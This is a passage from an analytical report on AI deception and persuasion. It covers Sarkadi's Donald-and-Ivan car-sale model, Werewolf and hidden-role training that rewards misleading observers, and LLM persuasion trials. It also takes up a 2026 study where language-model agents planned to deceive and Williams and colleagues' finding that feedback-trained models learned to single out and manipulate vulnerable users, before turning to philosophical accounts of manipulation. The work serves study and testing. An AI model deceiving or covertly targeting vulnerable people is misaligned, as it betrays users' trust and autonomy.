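2. Donald simulates answering "yes". Ivan would believe that the car is safe and conclude that he should buy it, which is what Donald wants.
3. Donald estimates the chance that this lie will succeed.
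4. If the estimate reaches Donald's threshold, he lies. Otherwise he tells the truth.
5. Ivan compares his trust in Donald with a threshold of his own. If his trust is high enough, he believes the answer. If not, he believes the *opposite*.

The estimate in step 3 is a product:

```
estimated success = trust × communicative skill × confidence in the model
```

Trust is how much Ivan trusts Donald's answer, skill is how well Donald can read that trust, and confidence is how sure Donald is of his model of Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues took trust and skill from interpersonal deception theory, an account of how people deceive one another in conversation. According to the theory, deceivers are also more likely to give something away when they have too much to keep track of, but Sarkadi and colleagues left this effect for future work.

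The thresholds come from the agents' profiles. A reckless Donald lies if his estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Ivan believes answers if his trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if it is at least 0.75.

In the case that Sarkadi and colleagues work through, trust is 0.4, and skill and confidence are both 0.8. Donald's estimate is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. They follow a cautious Donald and a sceptical Ivan step by step, and their rules give the results for the other pairings:

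| Donald | Ivan | Donald's answer | Ivan's reaction | Does Ivan wrongly believe the car is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | "No" (true) | Disbelieves it | Yes |
| Cautious | Credulous | "No" (true) | Believes it | No |
| Reckless | Sceptical | "Yes" (false) | Disbelieves it | No |
| Reckless | Credulous | "Yes" (false) | Believes it | Yes |

Scepticism protects Ivan from the reckless Donald's lie, but it also makes him reject the cautious Donald's honest warning.

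The paper's full car-sale example pairs a reckless Donald with a sceptical Ivan whose trust is 0.8. Donald's estimate rises to 0.512, so he lies, and this time Ivan trusts him enough to believe the lie. If Donald were cautious, he would tell the truth. With his skill and confidence at 0.8, his estimate cannot exceed 0.64, however much Ivan trusts him.

A lie can fail only when Donald is reckless and Ivan is sceptical. Donald's estimate multiplies Ivan's trust by numbers no greater than 1, so it can't be higher than that trust. A cautious Donald lies only if his estimate is at least 0.75, so Ivan's trust must also be at least 0.75, which is enough for either a credulous or a sceptical Ivan to believe the lie. Whenever a reckless Donald decides to lie, a credulous Ivan also trusts him enough to believe it.

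The Jason rule that makes Donald answer "yes" checks what Ivan would conclude, but not whether Donald thinks the car is safe. It would produce the same answer about a safe car, so the rule alone does not show whether Donald is deceiving Ivan.

In one version of the model, Donald could also say something false even after caution leads him not to deceive. The Jason program has him answer truthfully, but the paper's general algorithm picks at random from the answers he predicts will not create the belief he wants. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", both versions choose the truth, but with more answers available, the algorithm could choose a different falsehood.

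### Can Donald deceive without trying?

Sarkadi and colleagues use the term "unintended deception" for the honest warning that leaves the sceptical Ivan with a false belief. They consider this their most significant result because it suggests that scepticism can help a deceiver.

The name conflicts with their definition of deception as an *intention* to cause a false belief. They also state that an outcome can't be called deception if Donald did not bring it about through deceptive reasoning. The case fits only their separate definition of "successful deception", which requires that Ivan end up with a belief that Donald wants him to have and thinks is false. Donald still wants Ivan to buy the car, but in Bratman's terms this is a desire without an intention, because Donald has decided not to act on it.

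Heidenreich notes that some philosophers, such as Jonathan Adler, accept that deception can be unintentional, but that most do not. In his chapter in Castagna and colleagues' handbook, Sarkadi defends modelling such cases because they affect whether a deceptive agent should be held responsible. That is a good reason to study them, but an investigator would still need to distinguish a false belief that Donald planned from one that he merely welcomed. (Causal definitions of intent offer a way to test for the difference.)

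The result also depends on an implausible rule. If trust is the probability that Donald's answer is true, a sceptical Ivan with a trust of 0.74 thinks the answer is probably true, yet he adopts the opposite belief, which has a probability of only 0.26. A more reasonable rule would have him believe the answer at 0.75 or above, believe the opposite at 0.25 or below, and suspend judgement in between. With a trust of 0.4, he would then remain undecided about the car and have no reason to buy it.

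With that change, the honest warning would no longer mislead Ivan, even though he would still demand just as much trust before believing anything. The harm therefore comes from treating distrust as evidence for the opposite, not from demanding strong evidence. The credulous Ivan also infers the opposite when his trust falls below 0.25, but he has better reason to, because he then thinks the answer is probably false.

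### What the estimate leaves out

Donald estimates his chance of success at 0.256 whether Ivan is sceptical or credulous. Under the model's rules, the lie is certain to fail if Ivan is sceptical and certain to succeed if he is credulous. Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that Ivan's profile can make the estimate inaccurate. If Donald knew the profile, he could create the false belief in either case, by lying to a credulous Ivan or telling the truth to a sceptical one.

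Multiplying the three numbers also treats them as independent, but Sarkadi and colleagues say that Donald's estimate of Ivan's trust depends on Donald's skill. If trust and skill are probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, the probability of having both could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how they are related. Multiplying by a confidence of 0.8 gives an estimate between 0.16 and 0.32. The reckless Donald's threshold of 0.25 lies inside that range, so whether he lies depends on the assumption of independence.

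The formula also treats skill oddly, because less skill always lowers Donald's estimate of the buyer's trust and so makes him more careful. Someone who is bad at reading trust might be expected to make more mistakes in both directions. He might easily be too confident, for example, because he thinks a suspicious buyer trusts him completely.

A small difference in trust can also change the outcome. If Ivan's trust were 0.39 instead of 0.4, the estimate would be 0.2496, and the reckless Donald would tell the truth. The sceptical Ivan would then end up with the false belief, and the credulous Ivan would not. This would reverse both of the reckless Donald's results in the table. A real dealer could hardly measure a buyer's trust to within 0.01.

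Sarkadi and colleagues chose the values of trust, skill and confidence, and say that how to calculate them was outside the scope of their paper. Their evaluation lists the outcomes that follow from each range of values. This shows what the rules imply, but not how often real dealers deceive buyers or whether sceptical people draw the opposite conclusion.

### Exploiting a sceptic on purpose

A deceiver who understood the sceptical Ivan could mislead him by telling the truth. Donald can't plan this, because he always simulates an Ivan who believes him. When he simulates answering "no", he predicts that Ivan will think the car is unsafe, so he rejects the answer as useless for making the sale.

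To see its value, he would have to reason like this:

1. Ivan thinks that I say the opposite of what I believe.
2. If I say that the car is unsafe, Ivan will think that I believe it is safe.
3. Ivan will then believe that it is safe, and decide to buy it.

In step 2, Donald forms a belief about what Ivan thinks Donald believes, which requires a second-order theory of mind. But in the model, Donald has only a first-order theory of mind, and Sarkadi and colleagues say that deliberately exploiting a sceptic would require a higher order.

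Donald could make the same prediction from a simple stored rule, "Ivan believes the opposite of what I tell him", without representing why Ivan does so. That might be enough for one sale. But suppose a mechanic tells Ivan that the car really was unsafe. Ivan learns that Donald was honest and may believe his next answer. Donald could predict that Ivan would change his mind about him by using a second-order model, but not by using the stored rule.

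If Donald used the truth this way, he would be deceiving someone under this report's definition, because he would intentionally cause a belief that he thinks is false. He would not be lying, because he believes what he says.

### Detecting deception

At a given level of trust, the sceptical Ivan rejects a true answer as readily as a false one, so he is not detecting deception. In his handbook chapter, Sarkadi distinguishes the ability to detect deception from a tendency to believe or disbelieve. He compares three of his own models and finds that the 2019 model of Donald and Ivan represents only the tendency, while another, in which a deceiver has to get an interrogator to accept a story, represents detection. Both agents in that model build arguments from what they think the other knows, but Sarkadi and his coauthors had not implemented the model as a program.

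To do better, Ivan could consider what Donald wants. Suppose that half of the cars for sale are safe, and that Donald says "safe" about every safe car and half of the unsafe ones. If he says that a car is safe, the probability that it is safe rises only from 0.5 to 0.67. If he says that it is unsafe, it certainly is, because he never says this about a safe car. If Ivan understood that Donald wants to sell cars, he would therefore be wary of praise but believe a warning, since a warning loses Donald a sale. This requires only a first-order theory of mind, and it would prevent the mistake that Sarkadi and colleagues attribute to scepticism.

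*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar evidence in offers that sound too good to be true. The offers come from games of Diplomacy between people, where players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the value of actions from the rewards that follow, to estimate what would happen under alternative choices. A detector that can estimate what an offer is worth to each side does not have to rely only on how sincere the wording sounds.

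A deceiver can adapt to a detector that looks for motives. If buyers believe warnings that seem to go against Donald's interest, he can admit that the tyres are worn so that they trust him about the brakes. A buyer who does not consider this possibility cannot explain Donald's behaviour. The same problem arises whenever a deceiver reasons at a higher order than its target can represent.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues try to reduce this kind of deception by adding anomaly detection to the interactive POMDPs described earlier. The agent watches for behaviour that is unlikely under every explanation it is considering, like leaving without a drink in the coffee example.

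For example, suppose a buyer considers only two types of dealer, an honest one who almost always reports every fault and a crooked one who almost never reports any. The buyer meets a dealer who admits to worn tyres but hides faulty brakes, which the buyer discovers after the sale. If each type has a 0.02 chance of behaving this way, Bayes' rule still leaves them equally likely, so the buyer seems to have two reasonable explanations. But if the dealer does the same in three sales, the probability of that record is only about eight in a million for either type. The buyer can conclude that neither description is right and stop relying on the dealer.

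The buyer must also decide how unlikely the behaviour has to be before raising an alarm. A strict limit would lead the buyer to accuse honest dealers who are merely unusual, while a loose one would give a patient deceiver more time.

### How deception might spread

When deceivers and detectors both adapt, each has a reason to model the other more deeply. One of Sarkadi's later papers, which Mirsky and colleagues cite, describes this as an arms race and concludes in its title that deception drives the emergence of higher-level theory of mind in agent societies. Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, modelled the evolution of lies, bullshit and deception in such societies. The three might spread differently, because an agent can lie or bullshit without modelling its target. Deception may therefore spread only where its extra success justifies the extra computation.

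*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports on language-model agents that evolved their strategies in a competitive setting. Even when the process favoured neither deception nor honesty, the agents often wrote in their internal reflections that they would deceive. Google's Gemini did so in 80% of turns and Alibaba's Qwen in 60%. When the process favoured deception, the agents moved from choosing to deceive to making their existing falsehoods more persuasive. When it favoured honesty, the effect varied by model.

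The researchers used these reflections to distinguish deliberate deception from hallucination, in which a language model produces a falsehood by mistake. A written plan to deceive is better evidence of intent than a false statement alone. But as with ToM-agent's written reasons, the plan may not have caused the message that followed. It is also hard to tell whether the model was lying or bullshitting, because that depends on whether it had any view of the truth, and it has no belief base to check.

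## Testing whether modelling the other mind changes the outcome

Modelling a target takes an agent extra work, which is worthwhile only if it changes what the target does. A tester can check this by running the same agent with and without its model, or with a shallower one, and keeping everything else fixed. Suppose the second program in the house has the goal of getting the robot to leave the fern alone. A tester could replay the same fifty days twice with the same messages available, let the program consult its model of the robot only in the second run, and compare how often the robot stays away. A high success rate with the model would prove little by itself, because a program that picked messages at random might do as well.

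TomAbd's Hanabi test came close to this design, since its teams played the same shuffles with inference on and off. The predator and prey simulation did not, because its two runs started from different conditions.

### Twenty games of Werewolf

Dias and colleagues compared a Werewolf that had a first-order theory of mind with one that had a second-order theory of mind, each playing against four first-order victims. In each round, every player accuses another, and the player the group agrees on leaves the game. The Werewolf wins if it is still in the game when only one victim remains.

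Each version played ten games. The first-order Werewolf lost all of them, while the second-order one won two and lasted 0.6 turns longer on average. Dias and colleagues concluded that the results support their hypothesis that a second-order agent deceives more successfully.

Fisher's exact test shows how weak the evidence is. If the order of theory of mind made no difference, the two wins could have fallen anywhere among the twenty games. The probability that both would go to the same version is:

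```
p = 2 × (10 choose 2) / (20 choose 2) = 2 × 45 / 190 ≈ 0.47
```

Chance alone would therefore produce a split this uneven almost half the time. With ten games each, the second-order Werewolf would have needed five wins to none to bring p below 0.05. More games would have been easy to run, since every player was a program. At the same win rates, thirty games each would have given six wins to none and a p of about 0.02. The extra 0.6 turns are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say how much the games varied in length. *Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013), a shorter account of the same runs, more cautiously calls the results "initial".

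The two versions also followed different strategies, a problem that more games would not have solved. The first-order Werewolf tried to eliminate victims who suspected it and to turn suspicion on someone nobody had accused yet. The second-order Werewolf joined existing accusations to avoid attention. But a Werewolf can follow a rule of accusing someone who already stands accused without modelling what the victims think about it. If a first-order Werewolf with that rule did as well, the strategy would explain the result, rather than the deeper model.

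### What sixty viewers thought

Dias and colleagues also asked whether people would notice the difference. They recruited 60 participants online, 55 of them aged 19 to 25, and randomly assigned each to watch a video of one version. The viewers tried to work out who was lying, then rated statements about the game on a scale from −2 to 2.

Viewers of the second-order version rated the liar as more intelligent, a better player and more successful at deceiving the others. These differences were large (effect sizes of about 0.5) and highly significant. Viewers also found the game somewhat more interesting (effect size 0.26).

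These p-values are more convincing than those from the games, but they concern only two videos. For each version, Dias and colleagues had chosen the run in which the Werewolf scored best. The first-order Werewolf never won, so its viewers saw a liar who was caught. The second-order Werewolf won twice, and its best run must have been one of those wins. Viewers who watch a liar win will naturally say that it deceived the other players. To separate the agent's skill from the result, the researchers could have shown each viewer a different game and compared only games that ended the same way.

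People's opinions of an agent also may not predict how it affects their behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on conversations about giving to charity. The agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

### How many orders are worth having

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, ran a much better controlled comparison. Their agents played competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors, against opponents that differed in order of theory of mind and in how fast they learned.

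Suppose an opponent has often played paper. The reasoning at each order runs as follows:

- A zero-order agent expects paper again and plays scissors.
- A first-order opponent expects those scissors and plays rock.
- A second-order agent expects that rock and plays paper.
- A third-order opponent expects that paper and plays scissors.

An agent that can reason at second order doesn't have to. It keeps a confidence between 0 and 1 in each order above zero and updates it after every game:

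```
prediction right:   new confidence = (1 − λ) × old confidence + λ
prediction wrong:   new confidence = (1 − λ) × old confidence
```

Here λ is the agent's learning speed. If λ is 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. If a lower order predicted the same move correctly, the agent leaves its confidence in the higher order unchanged. This stops it from crediting an opponent with deeper reasoning than the evidence requires.

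For each combination of learning speeds, the researchers averaged 500 trials of twenty games. In rock-paper-scissors, they found:

| Agent | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First order | Zero order | The agent wins more than it loses unless it learns very slowly |
| Second order | First order | Nearly as large an advantage |
| Third order | Second order | A small advantage, which can become a loss against a slow learner |
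| Fourth order | Third order | No advantage; the faster learner wins |

One possible reason for the drop is that rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so the chain of reasoning soon returns to a move it has already produced. De Weerd and colleagues checked this with a five-move version in which each move is beaten by exactly one other. The third-order agent did better against an opponent that never learned, but its advantage over a second-order opponent was still small. They found the same general pattern in all four of their games, one of which required planning over several rounds.

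These games leave no room for a deal that suits both sides. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), the same researchers used a negotiation game called Colored Trails. First-order agents made better offers than zero-order agents, and second-order agents did better still because they took competing offers into account. Orders beyond the second again brought diminishing returns.

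Reasoning more deeply about the other player can help an agent resist exploitation as well as carry it out. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) simulates a game in which an investor entrusts money to a trustee who is inclined to exploit the investor. If the trustee reasons one level deeper than the investor, the exploitation succeeds. If the investor reasons deeper, it recognises the trustee's intent and invests less. Behaviour hardly changes beyond level 4 in the paper's numbering.

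A designer therefore has good reason to try second-order modelling, but not to go further by default, because each further order adds many more nested models to maintain for what may be a small gain. The best order could differ in a task where agents know different things. In rock-paper-scissors, both players see every past move, so each can easily estimate what the other has learned.

### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

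In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built second-order modelling into an agent's training. In their main scenario, four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a green lumberjack harvests wood. Only the red player can see which team each of the other players belongs to.

The red agent estimates how an observer would interpret its next move, and receives a bonus for moves that make the observer less likely to identify it:

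```
ρ     = P(move | red) / P(move)
bonus = −log ρ
```

P(move) is how likely the observer thinks the move is, averaged over the roles the soldier might have. Suppose the observer thinks a soldier is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. A red soldier would fire east with probability 0.6, and a green or blue one with probability 0.1. The average is 0.2, so ρ is 3. Firing would raise the observer's suspicion that the soldier is red from 0.2 to 0.6, and the agent would lose about 1.1 points. If walking to the trees had a probability of 0.6 for a green soldier and 0.1 for the others, ρ would be 0.5, suspicion would fall to 0.1, and the agent would gain about 0.7 points.

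The estimate depends on what the observer knows. If the observer cannot see the general, a shot at the general looks less like a red move, and the agent loses less by firing.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the deception bonus and four without it. Both groups had the same modelling component, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewarding deception rather than that of being able to model an observer. They report that the bonus made the red agent better at deceiving others and at winning. The second-order model is needed only during training. The finished agent acts on its own observations alone and has no explicit record of what anyone believes.

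### Opponents who adapt

In these simulations, the opponent's maximum order never changes, but a person may start to think harder. Researchers tested this by having people play the Mod game, a much larger variant of rock-paper-scissors, against software agents with different orders of theory of mind. They used Bayesian model selection to estimate which order best explained each person's choices.

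People adapted their reasoning to the opponent. Those who knew they were playing against second- and third-order agents reasoned at up to fourth order and got better results. In earlier experiments with other games, people had used only lower orders. The estimates show which kind of reasoning best fits players' choices, but they could have made some of the same choices by following a simpler rule.

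People may also adapt to how their opponent reasons without being told about it. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes a repeated negotiation game in which people used second-order reasoning much more often when, unknown to them, their opponent was a second-order agent. The same paper cites evidence that people do not start using higher-order reasoning spontaneously.

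A test against a fixed target can overstate the long-term value of a deeper model. A modeller might exploit people for the first ten rounds and lose its advantage once they adapt, so a tester should report the result for each round as well as the average. Such a test can also understate that value, because in a negotiation a target who reasons more deeply may find a deal that is better for both sides.

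### Showing a persuader what the target thinks

Most of the recent experiments on influence use language models to persuade people. Unlike BDI agents, these models have no separate store of beliefs about the target that a tester could delete, so researchers vary the information they give the model about that person. Successful persuasion in these experiments is not enough to show manipulation, since a person may change her mind because of a good argument.

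*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. This makes nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. Two of those four would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, and the other two would lead it to choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to reveal the first two and withhold the others, because telling the target everything will fail.

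In the "revealed" condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask or guess. A persuader that disclosed n facts at random, with repeats allowed, would succeed with this probability:

```
P(success) = (7/9)^n × [ 1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n ]
```

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. The product is highest when n is 6, at about 7.5%.

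The researchers compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. They used three kinds of target: a bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing and never changed its values, people role-playing with assigned values, and people acting on their own values.

| Target | Persuader | Success, mind revealed | Success, mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 65% | 6% |
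| Bot | People | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| People with their own values | People | 54% | 37% |

The first row gives the clearest evidence that information about the target's mind can change the outcome. With the same game and the same bot, o3 succeeded 65% of the time when it was told what the bot knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out for itself. It used the information well when it had it, but was poor at getting it. In the hidden condition, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions about the bot's knowledge or values and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 such questions and disclosed 2.5 facts.

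The evidence from games with human targets is much weaker. When the targets had assigned values, o3's rise from 51% to 66% was not statistically significant. When they had their own values, the rise from 43% to 94% was significant under the planned analysis but not when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. Only 18 games remained in the 94% group. The researchers had excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values inferred from a survey.

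Moore and colleagues then asked what the bot would have chosen given the same facts as the people with assigned values. In the hidden condition, o3 had persuaded 51% of those people, but the same disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. People must have responded to something besides the disclosures. They volunteered information, and they sometimes chose the persuader's option when it was no worse for them. The persuaders may also have changed what people cared about.

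This did not generally leave the people worse off. In 19% of games they chose better, by their assigned values, than the bot would have, and they almost never chose worse. A high rate of persuasion can therefore reflect cooperation as well as exploitation.

The result with the bot has possible explanations besides a poor theory of mind. o3 may have had trouble planning over several turns or dealing with such an unhelpful partner. It is also an older model, so its 6% is not an estimate of how systems in late 2026 would perform.

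### How much personal information adds

Outside the laboratory, a persuader is more likely to know someone's age, politics or personality than the exact beliefs behind a decision. Such information may help it guess those beliefs, but a profile such as "aged 45, votes Conservative" doesn't include what the person believes about a policy or about what the persuader thinks.

The best-known evidence for personalisation is a trial reported in Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). In the working paper, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Participants' odds of moving towards their opponent's view were 81.7% higher against GPT-4 with personal information about them than against a person. For example, a 50% chance against a person would rise to about 65% against the personalised GPT-4.

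That figure combines the effects of personal information and of replacing a human debater with GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4 still did better than people, but not significantly (p = 0.31). Its advantage was significant only with the information, but this does not establish that the two conditions differ. Later authors have treated the figure as the effect of personalisation alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the trial's 2025 publication for an 81.2% increase over a persuader "without personalization data", and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

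Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison in a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about political issues and rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Others were trained on this kind of information along with nine demographic and political details, or used a scoring system trained on it.

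Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the model | 0.43 |
| Using ten times the computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a scoring model (Llama models) | 2.32 |
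| Holding a conversation instead of showing a fixed message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The average shift across all conditions was 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of it.

Modelling the target could still matter, because this comparison measures only the value of having some information about the person in advance. Even the "unpersonalised" models talked to each participant for an average of seven turns, during which people could explain their opinions and object to arguments. The scoring model in the table is also a model of how people react, although it contains no explicit beliefs or desires. At each turn, it estimates how far each of at least twelve possible replies would shift the person's opinion, and the system sends the best one.

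Incorrect personal information can also make an appeal less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compares personalised, generic and falsely personalised appeals for donations. The personalised appeals raised more than the generic ones in only one of the two studies, and the falsely personalised appeals did worst in both. A persuader that is unsure of its model of someone may therefore do better with a generic message.

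*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which method makes the best use of personal information, and by how much, rather than whether personalisation helps. Its reason is that a persuader with personal information can do everything that one without it can do, and more. The argument is sound for a persuader that knows when to ignore the information, but the falsely personalised appeals show that it can fail for one that doesn't.

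There is little evidence on whether modelling the other mind changes the outcome. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. It also notes that researchers almost always measure whether people changed their minds, but not the psychological process behind the change. Without measuring that process, a trial can't establish whether a tailored message worked by changing the belief it targeted.

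### Outperforming expert persuaders

Language models can out-persuade even people who have spent years learning to read an audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 targets. The models were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary people and 4.6 points over the debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

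The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was, and did so better than the number of *accurate* claims. The targets mostly could not tell which claims were false. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on information. Tailoring may still have contributed, however, because the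 experiment did not remove the AI's ability to tailor its arguments, and shorter messages also made people feel less understood.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give real money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

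### Rare targets

A small average effect can come from a large effect on a few people. An average of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by about that much, or that 2% of people moved by 21.5 points and the rest did not move at all. The second pattern would be more worrying, particularly if the 2% were the people least able to resist.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

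Nobody gave these models a theory of mind or told them to exploit anyone. A model could learn this pattern from conversational cues that predicted which users would reward manipulation, without representing what any user believed. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how often this happens with real people.

A tester could send the model the same request from two simulated users who differ only in a sign of vulnerability, such as a remark that one of them always follows the model's advice, and compare the replies over many pairs. This would reveal more than sampling ordinary conversations. In a hundred of those, only about two would involve vulnerable users, and the tester might dismiss any manipulation in those two as isolated errors.

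## Judging whether an influence is manipulative

To tell manipulation from a good argument, a tester needs a standard for judging the method of influence as well as its effect. Bosse and colleagues use "manipulation" in a broad sense that does not provide one. People ordinarily use the word as a criticism, and philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence deserve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. The answer to one limits the answer to the other. If manipulation included every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and was always wrong, it would be wrong to charm a friend into staying for dinner. To avoid that conclusion, one has to define manipulation more narrowly or accept that some of it is justified.

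### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. More fully, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. A manipulator might lie, play on someone's desires without their noticing, or use a mental shortcut such as the tendency to copy other people's choices.

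In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion, imagining a manager who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer evenings bring in more customers or offers overtime pay, because they can weigh what she offers and refuse. She coerces them if she threatens their jobs and leaves them no acceptable alternative. In all these cases, the staff know what she is doing and can explain afterwards why they stayed. People who have been manipulated can't give that explanation, because they don't know what influenced them.

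Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for this definition, because people commonly call them manipulation even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who uses these tactics has usually tried to hide them and failed. On their view, such a person is manipulative, but strictly speaking has manipulated someone only if the target was unaware. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. The reply doesn't cover this case, because Mark isn't trying to hide anything. Susser and colleagues could call it coercion, but only if eating the lunch is her one acceptable option.

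A different reply is that the manipulator's *purpose* has to be hidden, even if the influence is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Radim Belohrad. Someone who knows she is being influenced, but not why, may see no reason to resist. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation by AI systems as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Such a definition would apply to an assistant that openly recommends a hotel without revealing that it earns a commission. It still doesn't apply to Mark, whose purpose is obvious.

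Treating hidden influence as manipulation can also include too much. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. For example, a program without a theory of mind cannot discover that another agent is trying to influence it, so every plan that affects it is covert, even a plan to give it accurate information.

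### Bypassing reason, and applying pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people can be manipulated while they are deliberating. It lists ten tactics that a man called Irving might use to change a woman's plans, including exaggeration, guilt and making her doubt her own judgement, and she keeps deliberating under all of them. An older view excludes these cases because it holds that manipulation works without engaging the target's reason. The usual example is a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, though real subliminal advertising probably has no such power.

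Lies show the problem most clearly. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner reasons well from this false premise and starts cleaning. A defender of the view can reply that manipulation *subverts* reason without bypassing it, and that supplying a false premise is one way to do so. But the defender then needs a standard for good reasoning to say what counts as subverting it.

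Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that makes refusing worse for the person but falls short of coercion. This definition covers Mark's threat but not the lie about the mother's visit, which pressures no one. Klenk credits Marcia Baron with the response that pressure and trickery are separate forms of manipulation. Klenk objects that this gives up on a single explanation, and that nobody has yet analyzed pressure well. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), the philosopher Robert Noggle accepts that each idea covers only some of the clear cases and tries to bring both under one account.

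Pressure alone is also too broad a test for manipulation. A shop that charges a late fee puts pressure on its customers, but if the fee is reasonable and printed on the bill, few people would call it manipulative.

### Making someone fall short of a norm

Klenk quotes Noggle, who in 1996 defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Under these norms, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Noggle compares the three to levers that a manipulator moves away from their ideal settings.

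Noggle's account uses the settings that the manipulator considers ideal for the target, so someone who sincerely passes on a false rumour is not manipulating anyone, just as a sincere mistake is not a lie. Anne Barnhill otherwise accepts the account, but would use ideals that serve the target's interests.

Noggle's account is easy to apply to a BDI agent's messages about facts. If the second program in the house tries to make the robot believe that the soil is damp, a reviewer can look up whether the program itself believes this. The account is harder to apply to attempts to influence the robot's desires, because the program would also need a record of what the robot has reason to want, and the models of other minds described so far don't include one.

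Klenk gives several counterexamples besides Mark. The hardest is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk considers this manipulation, although the voters' beliefs and reasoning are sound. Noggle could reply that if she wants them to think she cares, she is trying to give them a false belief about herself, which his account covers. If she never pretends to care, it is much less clear that she has manipulated anyone.

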